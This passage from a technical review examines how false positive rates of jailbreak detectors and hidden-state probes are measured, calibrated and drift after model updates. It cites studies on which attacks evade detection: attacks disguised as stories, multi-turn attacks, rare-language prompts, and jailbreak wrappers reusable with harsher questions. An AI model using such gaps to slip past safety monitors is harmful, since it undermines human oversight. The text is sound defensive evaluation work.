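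The argument from privacy research only partly applies to jailbreak detection, because the goals differ. Someone who can identify even a few people in a medical dataset with near certainty has already breached their privacy, so a TPR of a few per cent can be alarming. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two methods with AUROCs of about 0.81 on a set of images, and treats a TPR of 2.76% at a very low FPR as a clear advantage for one of them. A jailbreak detector with that TPR would miss about 97 of every 100 attacks. The privacy literature supports the choice of measure, but is little help in deciding what counts as a good result for a safeguard.

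### How many of the flags are right

Even a good TPR at a low FPR doesn't tell a provider what share of the flagged cases are attacks. That share, called precision, also depends on how common attacks are. If *p* is the share of traffic that consists of attacks, then:

*precision = p × TPR / ( p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR )*

Consider a service that handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are attacks.

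| | FPR 1%, TPR 90% | FPR 0.05%, TPR 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 900 | 800 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 99,990 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 14% |

At the looser setting, more than 99 flags in 100 are false alarms. Raising the TPR would hardly help, since catching all 1,000 attacks would increase precision to only 1.0%. The stricter setting misses another 100 attacks but removes about 95,000 false alarms. At a TPR of 80%, the FPR would have to fall to 0.008%, or one harmless exchange in 12,500, for half the flags to be correct.

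Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that detects break-ins to computer systems. His example was a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms would be real only if its FPR were about 1 in 100,000 or lower. At an FPR of 0.1%, only 2% would be real. A later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false.

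Precision matters most when a person has to read the flagged exchanges or when a flag can get an account suspended. If a flag only causes an automatic refusal, the FPR is more useful, because it is the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) correctly objects that reporting the TPR at a low FPR ignores how rare true positives are. Carlini and colleagues preferred the two rates to precision because they don't depend on how common the thing being detected is, which researchers often don't know. Outside researchers often don't know how common jailbreaks are either, but they can estimate a detector's TPR and FPR from test data. A provider that knows how common jailbreaks are in its own traffic can then work out the precision.

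### False positive rate and flag rate

Providers often set a threshold on unlabelled traffic, by choosing what share of all exchanges to flag. This is the flag rate, and it mixes attacks with false alarms:

*flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR*

In the example above, the flag rate is 1.01% at an FPR of 1%, so the two rates barely differ. The difference becomes large when attacks are about as common as the flags the provider is willing to accept.

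In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) took about 19,700 prompts from the WildChat collection and looked for jailbreaks among the 1,200 whose answers had been labelled toxic. They found 54, or 0.27% of the total. A perfect detector set to flag 0.1% of the 19,700 prompts would flag 20 of the 54 jailbreaks and nothing else. Its FPR would be zero, and it would miss the other 34 only because it had reached its limit on flagged prompts.

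A threshold set this way therefore tends to be stricter than the nominal figure suggests. This should matter little for Anthropic's classifiers, which look only for weapons requests. But for a detector meant to catch all jailbreaks, treating a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat as the FPR could be badly wrong.

### Tokens, answers and conversations

An FPR also needs a unit. A detector may produce a score for every token, every answer or every conversation, and a rate that is low for one of these can be high for another. If a detector makes *n* independent checks in a conversation, then:

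*chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ*

With 100 independent checks at an FPR of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one false positive in a conversation is 9.5%. To keep that chance at 0.1%, each check would need an FPR of about 0.001%.

Checks within a real conversation are correlated. A streaming probe averages over neighbouring tokens, so one odd phrase can raise many scores in a row, and some subjects produce high scores throughout. The false positive rate per conversation can therefore be anywhere from 0.1%, if every check raises its false alarms in the same conversations, to 10%, if no two false alarms fall in the same one. To control this rate directly, one can take the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold at the quantile of those maxima that matches the target rate. This works however the scores within a conversation are related.

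Axelsson faced a similar choice and grouped his million daily records into 100,000 events of ten records each. An FPR of 0.1% per event means 100 false alarms a day, whereas the same rate per record would mean about 1,000. For a chatbot, counting by user can also be useful. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a flag, can expect about seven wrongful flags a year.

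The unit also affects the TPR. Suppose a detector flags 80% of attempts, independently of one another, and an attacker makes five. There is a 67% chance that it misses at least one and a 99.97% chance that it flags at least one. The chance of a miss matters more if the provider only refuses flagged requests. The chance of a flag matters more if the provider suspends accounts after a flag and the attacker can't easily open another.

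### Catching attempts and catching harmful answers

Researchers can calculate the TPR over all attempted jailbreaks or only over those that get a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues report both for a method they call active monitoring. This method doesn't use hidden states, but comparing the two figures shows how much the choice can matter.

Active monitoring begins when a moderation tool flags a model's answer as harmful. A second language model then separates the prompt into the harmful question and the text around it, which may be a jailbreak. The method inserts ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, into that text and tries each resulting prompt on a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the method classifies the text as a jailbreak that works for many purposes.

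At an FPR of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all attempts. Most of the gap comes from the design, in which a failed attempt never gets past the first step. The two figures imply that about 85% of the attempts had succeeded.

Miss rates for successful jailbreaks are easy to confuse with miss rates for all attempts. The comparison at the start of the paper gives active monitoring a miss rate of 4.1%, which counts only successful jailbreaks. It gives the researchers' other detector, a text classifier that they retrained every week, a miss rate of 0.2%, which counts all attempts. Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts.

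The TPR over harmful answers leaves out attempts that fail anyway, so it is closer to what a provider cares about. Counting failed attempts is also useful, because an attempt may fail for reasons that won't protect the model next time. Piet and colleagues tested the jailbreaks that had not produced harmful answers and found that some were strong ones attached to a mild question. Someone could reuse the same text with a more harmful question.

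Counting harmful answers also requires a human or automatic judge. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a widely used automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter test of whether the content was actionable. They therefore report how many attack prompts a detector flags, and don't interpret the result as a share of harm prevented.

### Partial AUROC

One alternative to a single false positive rate is to average the TPR over a range of low ones. Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and some limit α. Dividing it by α gives the average:

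*average TPR = (1 / α) × area under the ROC curve from 0 to α*

*LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, reports partial AUROC beside the TPR at a low FPR and argues that partial AUROC is more stable because it summarises a range of the curve. This is an advantage when the TPR rises in jumps. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) uses a truncated AUROC as a compromise between the full area and a single point on the curve. In that paper, the full AUROC showed no clear winner among the methods, although one was clearly ahead at low false positive rates.

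However, partial AUROC has the same weakness as AUROC, on a smaller scale. For the middle detector in the table of normal scores, the average TPR up to an FPR of 1% is about 37.5%, but the TPR at 0.1% is only 22%. Nine tenths of the range lies above 0.1%, and the part below it contributes about 4% of the area. A provider that needs an FPR of 0.1% should calculate partial AUROC only up to that rate.

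### Accuracy and F1 at a default threshold

Many papers report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, with a case flagged when the probe gives it a probability of at least 0.5. Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a service where attacks are rare. In the example with 10 million exchanges, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% is 99.0% accurate, so by this measure it is worse than no detector.

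F1 avoids that absurdity by combining precision with the TPR:

*F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)*

But F1 depends heavily on the ratio of attacks to harmless exchanges in the test set. With 1,000 of each, a detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% has an F1 of 0.94. On the 10 million exchanges, the same detector has an F1 of 0.02. A detector can therefore have a high F1 on a balanced test set and still raise many false alarms in use.

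*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden-state probe trained to recognise dangerous instructions to household robots, including some that sound innocent, such as microwaving an egg. At the default threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was between 86% and 88%, depending on the model, but its FPR was between 11.7% and 13.7%. That rate would mean well over a million false alarms in 10 million exchanges. The paper reports the FPR and notes that accuracy alone can hide how many safe tasks a detector blocks.

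The probe also wrongly rejected a smaller share of safe tasks than language models asked to judge the same tasks, which rejected between 25% and 39% of them. But the detectors in that comparison had different false positive rates. When Wang, Wang and colleagues matched the probe's false positive rate to the judge's in a test with the smallest model, they could no longer detect a difference in accuracy.

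### Weighted error

A developer can also combine the two kinds of error into a single number, with weights that reflect how bad each is. Kramár and colleagues did this for Gemini by averaging the error rates on several sets of prompts, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The last weight is low because they considered occasional mistakes on those questions acceptable. They used this weighted error to choose each probe's threshold and to rank the results.

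The weights apply to rates, so how bad a missed attack counts relative to a false alarm also depends on how common attacks are. The example service has about 10,000 harmless exchanges for every attack, so one percentage point of FPR represents about 10,000 times as many exchanges as one percentage point of missed attacks. Giving the FPR ten times the weight of the miss rate therefore treats one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the attacks could lead to, and the number of false alarms would be different on a service with more attackers.

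Quite different detectors can also have the same low weighted error. With weights of 10 and 1, the error is 2.1% both for a detector with an FPR of 0.1% that misses 22% of attacks and for one with an FPR of 2% that misses 3%. The second wrongly flags 20 times as many people, and a provider with a firm limit on false alarms couldn't use it.

A probe with a low weighted error can still miss many attacks of particular kinds. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.6%, but it missed 42% of the attacks that a Gemini model had disguised as stories and 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

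The choice of weights can decide which detector ranks first. An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first place to eighth. An ordinary attention probe rises from ninth to third, although it misses 92% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The researchers changed the weight because the earlier one led to extremely high miss rates.

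A score that subtracts one rate from another is also a weighted measure, with equal weights. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a defence that adjusts a model's hidden states, and scores it as the share of attacks resisted minus the share of harmless requests refused. For one small Gemma model, the defence raised resistance to attacks from 43% to 63% and refusals of harmless requests from 8.7% to 11.7%. The score rose by 17.5 points although, as the paper acknowledges, the model became worse for ordinary users.

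### Where a single false positive rate misleads

Fixing the FPR avoids these hidden trade-offs, but it can make a result look more precise than it is. The ROC curve is sometimes so steep that a small change in the FPR greatly changes the result. In the case mentioned above, MTK caught 11% of a family of jailbreaks at a realised FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A paper that reported only one of these points would make the detector look either useless or perfect against that attack. Kramár and colleagues tried a measure with a hard limit on the FPR but dropped it because such jumps made the results confusing.

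A fixed FPR also gives every false alarm equal weight. The probe selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. In a test set made up mostly of ordinary prompts, the overall rate would be close to 0.7%, even though people asking about security would be wrongly flagged far more often.

The opposite problem arises when the harmless examples are too easy. Dang and colleagues found AUROC values close to 1.0 for an internal signal when they compared harmful requests with school maths problems. Using a strict FPR does not fix this, because almost any detector has a threshold that 99.9% of maths problems stay below and most harmful requests exceed.

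A false positive rate of 0.1% is sometimes the wrong point at which to measure a probe. If the probe only decides which exchanges to send to a classifier that needs more compute, it can flag several per cent of them without refusing anyone. The useful measure is then the share of attacks it sends to the classifier at that higher rate, and a probe that does poorly at 0.1% may do well there.

The TPR is an average over the attacks in the test set. A TPR of 80% could mean that every type of attack has a one-in-five chance of evading the detector, or that the detector catches every attack of four types and none of a fifth. In the second case, an attacker who finds the fifth type can evade the detector every time.

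Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with the TPR at one fixed FPR as an optional summary. On a linear axis, FPRs below 1% take up only the first hundredth of the plot's width, whereas a logarithmic axis gives the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as much space as the step from 10% to 100%. A provider can read off the TPR at the highest FPR it can accept, see how much a slightly different threshold would change that TPR, and check whether another detector's curve crosses this one.

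## Why the false positive rate in use differs from the target

A provider that sets a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% will rarely get exactly 0.1% once the detector is in use. The calibration set may have been too small to fix the threshold accurately, the provider's users may write different prompts from those in the set, or the provider may have updated the model since then. Any of these can multiply the number of false alarms while the AUROC stays almost the same. An evaluation therefore needs to report the realised FPR, measured on harmless examples outside the calibration set.

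### Too few harmless examples

Suppose a developer scores *n* harmless examples, sets the threshold at the *k*-th highest score and flags everything above it. Another sample from the same traffic would have a slightly different *k*-th highest score, and so a different FPR. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper on training data that models have memorised, proves how large this variation is. If the examples are independent and tied scores don't occur, the FPR over all traffic of the same kind follows a beta distribution:

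*realised FPR ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1), with an average of k / (n + 1)*

The sampling error depends only on *n* and *k*, so a better detector doesn't reduce it. Each harmless example's score can be replaced with the share of all harmless traffic that scores higher. For a randomly chosen harmless example, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, however good the detector is. The threshold corresponds to the *k*-th smallest of *n* such shares, which follows this beta distribution.

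| Harmless examples (*n*) | Target FPR | Rank of the threshold (*k*) | Realised FPR in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The range for 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1% comes from *FARE* (2026), which applies the same law to a detector of substituted image generators. The standard deviation of the FPR is 0.7 percentage points in the top row and 0.1 points with 10,000 examples and a target of 1%. It is roughly the average FPR divided by √*k*. Reducing it to about 10% of the target therefore takes a *k* of 100, or 100,000 harmless examples at a target of 0.1%.

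Even a large calibration set leaves roughly an even chance that the realised FPR is above the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and used each to set a threshold for an FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds achieved it. Their remedy is to choose a stricter rank, namely the largest *k* that satisfies

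*Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1*

Here α is the target FPR, C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* examples out of *n*, and δ is the risk of exceeding the target that the developer will accept. With 10,000 examples, a target of 0.1% and a risk of 5%, *k* = 5. The developer sets the threshold at the fifth highest score instead of the tenth, and the realised FPR averages 0.05%, half the target. The detector then misses any attacks that score between the two thresholds.

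In a small calibration set, even the highest score may not be strict enough. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest usable number of independent harmless cases:

*n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)*

Keeping the risk of exceeding the target false positive rate (FPR) to 5% requires at least 29 independent harmless cases for a target of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Gao tried to set thresholds for hidden-state monitors on four data sets. The one on AI agents that operate a web application had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, so Gao set no threshold. Gao recorded this as an abstention rather than an FPR of zero, because a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero regardless of its quality.

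The same arithmetic gives the "rule of three" for checking a threshold on new data. If a detector flags none of *m* harmless cases, its FPR is below about 3/*m* with 95% confidence. With no flags in 3,000 cases, for example, that limit is about 0.1%. If the detector flags some cases, the developer needs to test more harmless cases to establish the same limit.

| Harmless cases flagged | Harmless cases needed to show an FPR of at most 0.1% |
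|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

If a detector flags 10 of 10,000 harmless prompts, its measured false positive rate is 0.1%, but its true rate could be 0.17%. A test with 500 harmless prompts is much too small for a 0.1% target. Even if the detector flags none of them, its true rate could be 0.6%.

All these figures assume independent examples. A calibration set may contain paraphrases of one question, or many messages from one person, and related examples tend to get similar scores. If 10,000 examples are really 1,000 groups of ten near-copies, they give about as much information as 1,000 independent examples. At a target of 1%, the standard deviation of the realised FPR is then 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1. For this reason, Gao treats an agent's ten attempts at the same task as one case. Reusing the probe's training examples for calibration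 is worse, because training has already lowered the scores of the harmless ones. The threshold is then too low, and adding more training examples doesn't correct it.

Attacks mislabelled as harmless in the data used to set the threshold make it too high. Suppose a set of 10,000 examples contains ten unnoticed jailbreaks that outscore everything else. A developer who allows ten examples above the threshold will set it at the highest score of any truly harmless example. The FPR then averages about 0.01%, a tenth of the target, and the detector misses attacks it could have caught. This is realistic, since Piet and colleagues found that 0.27% of their WildChat prompts were jailbreaks. In test data, such errors make the FPR look too high, because each mislabelled attack that the detector flags counts as a false positive. If 0.27% of the test examples were mislabelled attacks and the detector flagged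 half of them, a true FPR of 0.1% would appear to be 0.23%.

Checking the labels takes little work at strict thresholds, because only the highest-scoring examples affect where the threshold goes. A developer with 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1% may need to read only the few dozen with the highest scores.

### A target of 0.1% in practice

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector for prompts that contain text or images. At each of several layers, the detector finds the labelled examples whose hidden states are most similar to the new prompt's and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares to get a score. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless examples in a validation set. For text, this set had 14,292 harmless prompts, all but 250 of which were exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models'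 knowledge. With a set of that size, sampling error alone would not normally push the realised false positive rate above about 0.2%.

The test set had 600 harmless text prompts from three other sources and 460 harmless prompts with images.

| Guarded model | Harmless text prompts flagged (of 600) | FPR on text | Harmless image prompts flagged (of 460) | FPR on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 36 | 6.0% | 0 | 0% |
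| Phi-3.5-vision | 3 | 0.5% | 49 | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 1 | 0.2% | 0 | 0% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, one would expect less than one flag in each set, so chance can't account for 36 or 49. Nor do the zeros show that SALLIE met its target on images. Azov and colleagues calculate that a detector with no flags in 460 cases could still have an FPR of 0.8%. (This is higher than the rule of three gives because their interval is two-sided.)

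The false alarms came mostly from particular sources. With Gemma-3, SALLIE flagged 11% of ordinary instructions and 7% of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but no hotel reviews. The scores of exam questions were evidently a poor guide to the scores of other harmless text.

The search for settings may also have contributed to the gap. For each model and type of input, Azov and colleagues compared 175 combinations of settings and kept the one that missed the fewest attacks within the FPR limit. This favours settings that happen to give low scores to the harmless validation examples. The beta law also no longer applies, because it assumes the developer fixed the detector before seeing those examples. When the researchers instead used settings shared between models and tuned only the threshold, SALLIE flagged none of the 460 harmless image prompts with Phi-3.5 and still caught 97.5% of the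 visual attacks. On text with Gemma-3, however, the FPR fell only from 6.0% to 4.3%, so the search was at most part of the problem there.

Azov and colleagues applied the same 0.1% limit on the same validation set to several earlier detectors. Among those that use hidden states, HiddenDetect had an FPR of 2% on the harmless test text, EEG-Defender 77% and PIShield 100%. The researchers chose the models and data, so these figures may not be typical of the detectors. But they show that a fair comparison requires matching realised rates as well as the same target.

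### A different kind of harmless traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the effect of the calibration data by setting thresholds on one kind of harmless prompt and measuring the FPR on another. They used four detectors that depend on a model's internals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) and, for comparison, windowed perplexity, which scores how unexpected a prompt's words are to a language model. They ran all five on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

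The researchers set the thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with a target FPR of 5%. They measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages from real users. They removed duplicates and used separate prompts to set and test the thresholds. The table gives the FPR measured on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
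|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false positive rate was between 2.3 and 5.4 times its target. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target. Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed below 5%.

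With only 200 calibration prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that sampling error would push the measured FPR above about 9% only one time in 20, and most of the results were above that even after a correction for the number of comparisons. On held-out Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR on ToxicChat was lower than with the Dolly thresholds. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little, so a few mislabelled attacks can't explain the result.

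Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the thresholds too low. For MTK and the linear probe, one likely reason, according to the researchers, is that both detectors use 800 harmless reference prompts, 300 of them from Dolly, and so treat other Dolly prompts as especially ordinary. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use these references, and their false positive rates also exceeded the target on ToxicChat with every model.

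The researchers then recalibrated the detectors on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on 500 others. This brought the FPR close to its target, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. For Llama-2, the table shows the average share of attacks caught across twelve attack families, with the actual FPR on ToxicChat in brackets.

| Detector | Dolly threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 1% target |
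|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% (23.6%) | 57.0% (5.4%) | 12.5% (1.4%) |
| Linear probe | 95.4% (19.8%) | 70.5% (4.0%) | 36.3% (1.2%) |
| GradSafe | 77.5% (7.8%) | 69.7% (4.4%) | 22.0% (1.0%) |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% (7.8%) | 48.8% (4.4%) | 7.9% (1.2%) |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% (16.2%) | 25.2% (6.0%) | 17.1% (0.6%) |

With the Dolly thresholds, MTK catches the most attacks, but it also flags almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. When all the detectors are recalibrated to an FPR near 5%, the linear probe and GradSafe have detection rates more than 12 points higher than MTK's. MTK still tells attacks from harmless prompts as well as it did before recalibration, but its lead depended on the higher FPR.

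Recalibration can also loosen the threshold. On Mistral, the threshold set on Dolly was too strict for HiddenDetect, and recalibration raised the method's average detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

At a target FPR of 1%, the four internal detectors caught an average of 0.8% to 41.6% of attacks, depending on the detector and model, and they missed some attack families almost entirely. The realised FPR on ToxicChat ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, which is about as much variation as one would expect from 1,000 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts. These rates show no sign of a remaining bias, but they are too imprecise for a provider to predict whether its FPR will be 0.5% or 1.5%.

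Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real prompts, than from Dolly to either, but the transfer was still imperfect. A provider therefore has good reason to set its threshold using its own recent traffic.

That traffic also changes. The overall FPR is an average of the rates for different kinds of use, weighted by how common each kind is:

*FPR = Σ (share of harmless traffic of one kind) × (FPR for that kind)*

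The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. If such conversations made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic and the rest was ordinary prompts, the overall FPR would be 0.8%. If their share rose to 10%, perhaps because a security firm became a customer, the overall FPR would rise to 1.8%, even though the FPR for each kind of conversation had not changed.

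A mismatch can also occur within a single benchmark. Gao tested a hidden-state probe on AgentDojo, in which an AI agent reads tool output containing malicious instructions and may carry them out. Gao set the probe's threshold at the fifth highest score among 100 harmless cases. By the beta law, this should have kept the FPR below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 new harmless cases, or 18.7%. If all the cases had come from the same distribution, a result that high would occur less than once in 500 tries. Developers can use this kind of calculation to distinguish bad luck from a calibration set that no longer represents new cases.

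### A changed model

A threshold can also become outdated when the traffic stays the same, because any update to the guarded model changes the hidden states that the detector uses. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set their thresholds for an FPR of 1%, and applied the same probes and thresholds to the next version. They studied 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two data sets, for a total of 18 main tests.

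The FPR at least doubled in ten of these 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B was applied to the version tuned to follow instructions. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the tests.

| Update | FPR after the update, as a multiple of the FPR before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
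|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruct stage | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

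(Shire and Kim averaged each multiple over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the top figure differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

The last row may be the most dangerous for a provider. Providers tend to notice a rise in the FPR because users complain about wrongful refusals, but nobody would complain if false alarms and detections both fell. After the Mistral-7B-Instruct update, false alarms almost disappeared, while the probe flagged only half as many harmful prompts as before.

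The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful prompts still outscore harmless ones just as often, but more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim tested a rule that flags a probe as outdated if its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. The rule flagged no probes in any of the 18 main tests.

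Their alternative uses the first two moments of the harmless scores, which here means the average and the standard deviation. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the average and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. The two-moment model assumes that the update shifts and stretches all the harmless scores together:

*new score ≈ μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀*

The modelled FPR is the fraction of these modelled scores that exceed the old threshold. For nine of the updates, the researchers recorded their predictions before they had any scores. The two-moment model predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% for a model with only a shift. The FPR hardly changed in many of these combinations, which made it easier to predict. In the 22 where it did change, the two-moment model was that close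 in 77.3%.

This model explains the change using harmless prompts from the test set. For a check that a provider could run, Shire and Kim calculate the moments from the stored calibration prompts and assume a normal distribution:

*estimated change in FPR = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]*

Here *T* is the threshold, and Φ again gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Suppose the harmless scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gave an FPR of 1%. If the update moves the average to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated FPR rises to 8.3%. Ignoring the change in the standard deviation would give 6.3%.

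The check raises an alarm if the estimate has at least doubled or halved. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, it caught 91.8% of the real changes of that size and correctly raised no alarm in 89.8% of the other cases. The AUROC rule caught 1.9% of those changes. Counting how many stored prompts exceed the old threshold after the update did about as well as the estimate, catching 93.6% of the changes and correctly passing 88.6% of the other cases, and is easier to explain.

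After a model update, the provider can restore the target FPR by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, sorting the new scores and setting a new threshold at the old target. This requires no new labels and no change to the probe. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine tests, most of which involved moving from a base model to an instruct model. The average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Any single reset still has the sampling error that comes with using 1,000 prompts, so a provider with a target of 0.1% would need to store far more.

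Resetting the threshold restores the FPR but not necessarily the detection rate. For Mistral-7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. In most of the other tests, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. The reset also depends on stored prompts that are trustworthy and still resemble what users write.

Using unlabelled live traffic instead is riskier. Shire and Kim kept the threshold at the same rank among 1,000 traffic prompts, of which 1% were harmful. This worked well while that share stayed the same. When it rose to 5% after the update, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, which made the detector more lenient. The FPR fell to less than a third of its target, and on one of the two data sets the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

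It is uncertain how often ordinary product updates cause this much damage. Nine of the ten large rises came from the ten tests that used a probe trained on a base model, which a provider would be unlikely to do for a chatbot. In most of those tests, the researchers also gave the updated model plain prompts, without the formatting that instruct models normally receive. The other eight tests are closer to real product updates, and only two of them showed a large change. In one, the FPR more than doubled after the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the prompt format had also changed. The other was the Mistral-7B-Instruct update that made the probe too lenient.

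Some providers have to preserve more than one threshold when they update a detector. Cisco notes that its customers use the same security detector at different levels of strictness, so each score has to correspond to the same FPR from one version to the next. Cisco has published software that recalibrates the scores on harmless data before each release, so a customer who wants an FPR of 0.1% can keep the same setting after an update.

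### What a credible report should state

A reader can't judge a claimed FPR without knowing how the developer arrived at it. The report should give the target and the realised rate separately, with the number of independent harmless cases behind each and the number flagged, so that readers can work out the margin of error. It should also name the sources of the calibration and test data and explain how the developer looked for mislabelled attacks. If the developer chose layers or other settings on the calibration data, the report should say so, because the usual margin of error then no longer holds.

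Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the actual false positive rate on traffic like the intended service's. For detectors such as MTK, they also recommend repeating the test with different reference prompts. Gao adds that the report should specify what counts as one case and when the detector reads its score. A developer with too few cases to test the target rate should say so and not report a rate.

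In an adequate report on an imaginary chatbot, the developer might state that it aimed for an FPR of 0.1% and set the threshold at the fifth highest score among 10,000 harmless conversations from October, one per user. The detector then flagged nine of 20,000 harmless conversations from November, a realised FPR of 0.045% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.09%). Among 800 conversations about computer security, it flagged four, or 0.5% (interval 0.1% to 1.3%). The developer would also name the exact model version, since these figures would be unreliable after the next update until it measured them again.

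## Which attacks are missed at a strict threshold

Once a provider has a threshold that gives the right false positive rate on its own traffic, it needs to know which attacks score below that threshold. The detector usually misses some attack families more than others, even when the attackers knew nothing about it and used published methods.

Suppose two detectors, each with an FPR of 0.1%, face the same 1,000 attacks.

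| Attack family | Attacks | Caught by detector A | Caught by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 500 | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) |
| Persuasion | 300 | 270 (90%) | 240 (80%) |
| Encoded text | 150 | 135 (90%) | 120 (80%) |
| Rare language | 50 | 1 (2%) | 40 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 881 (88%) | 800 (80%) |

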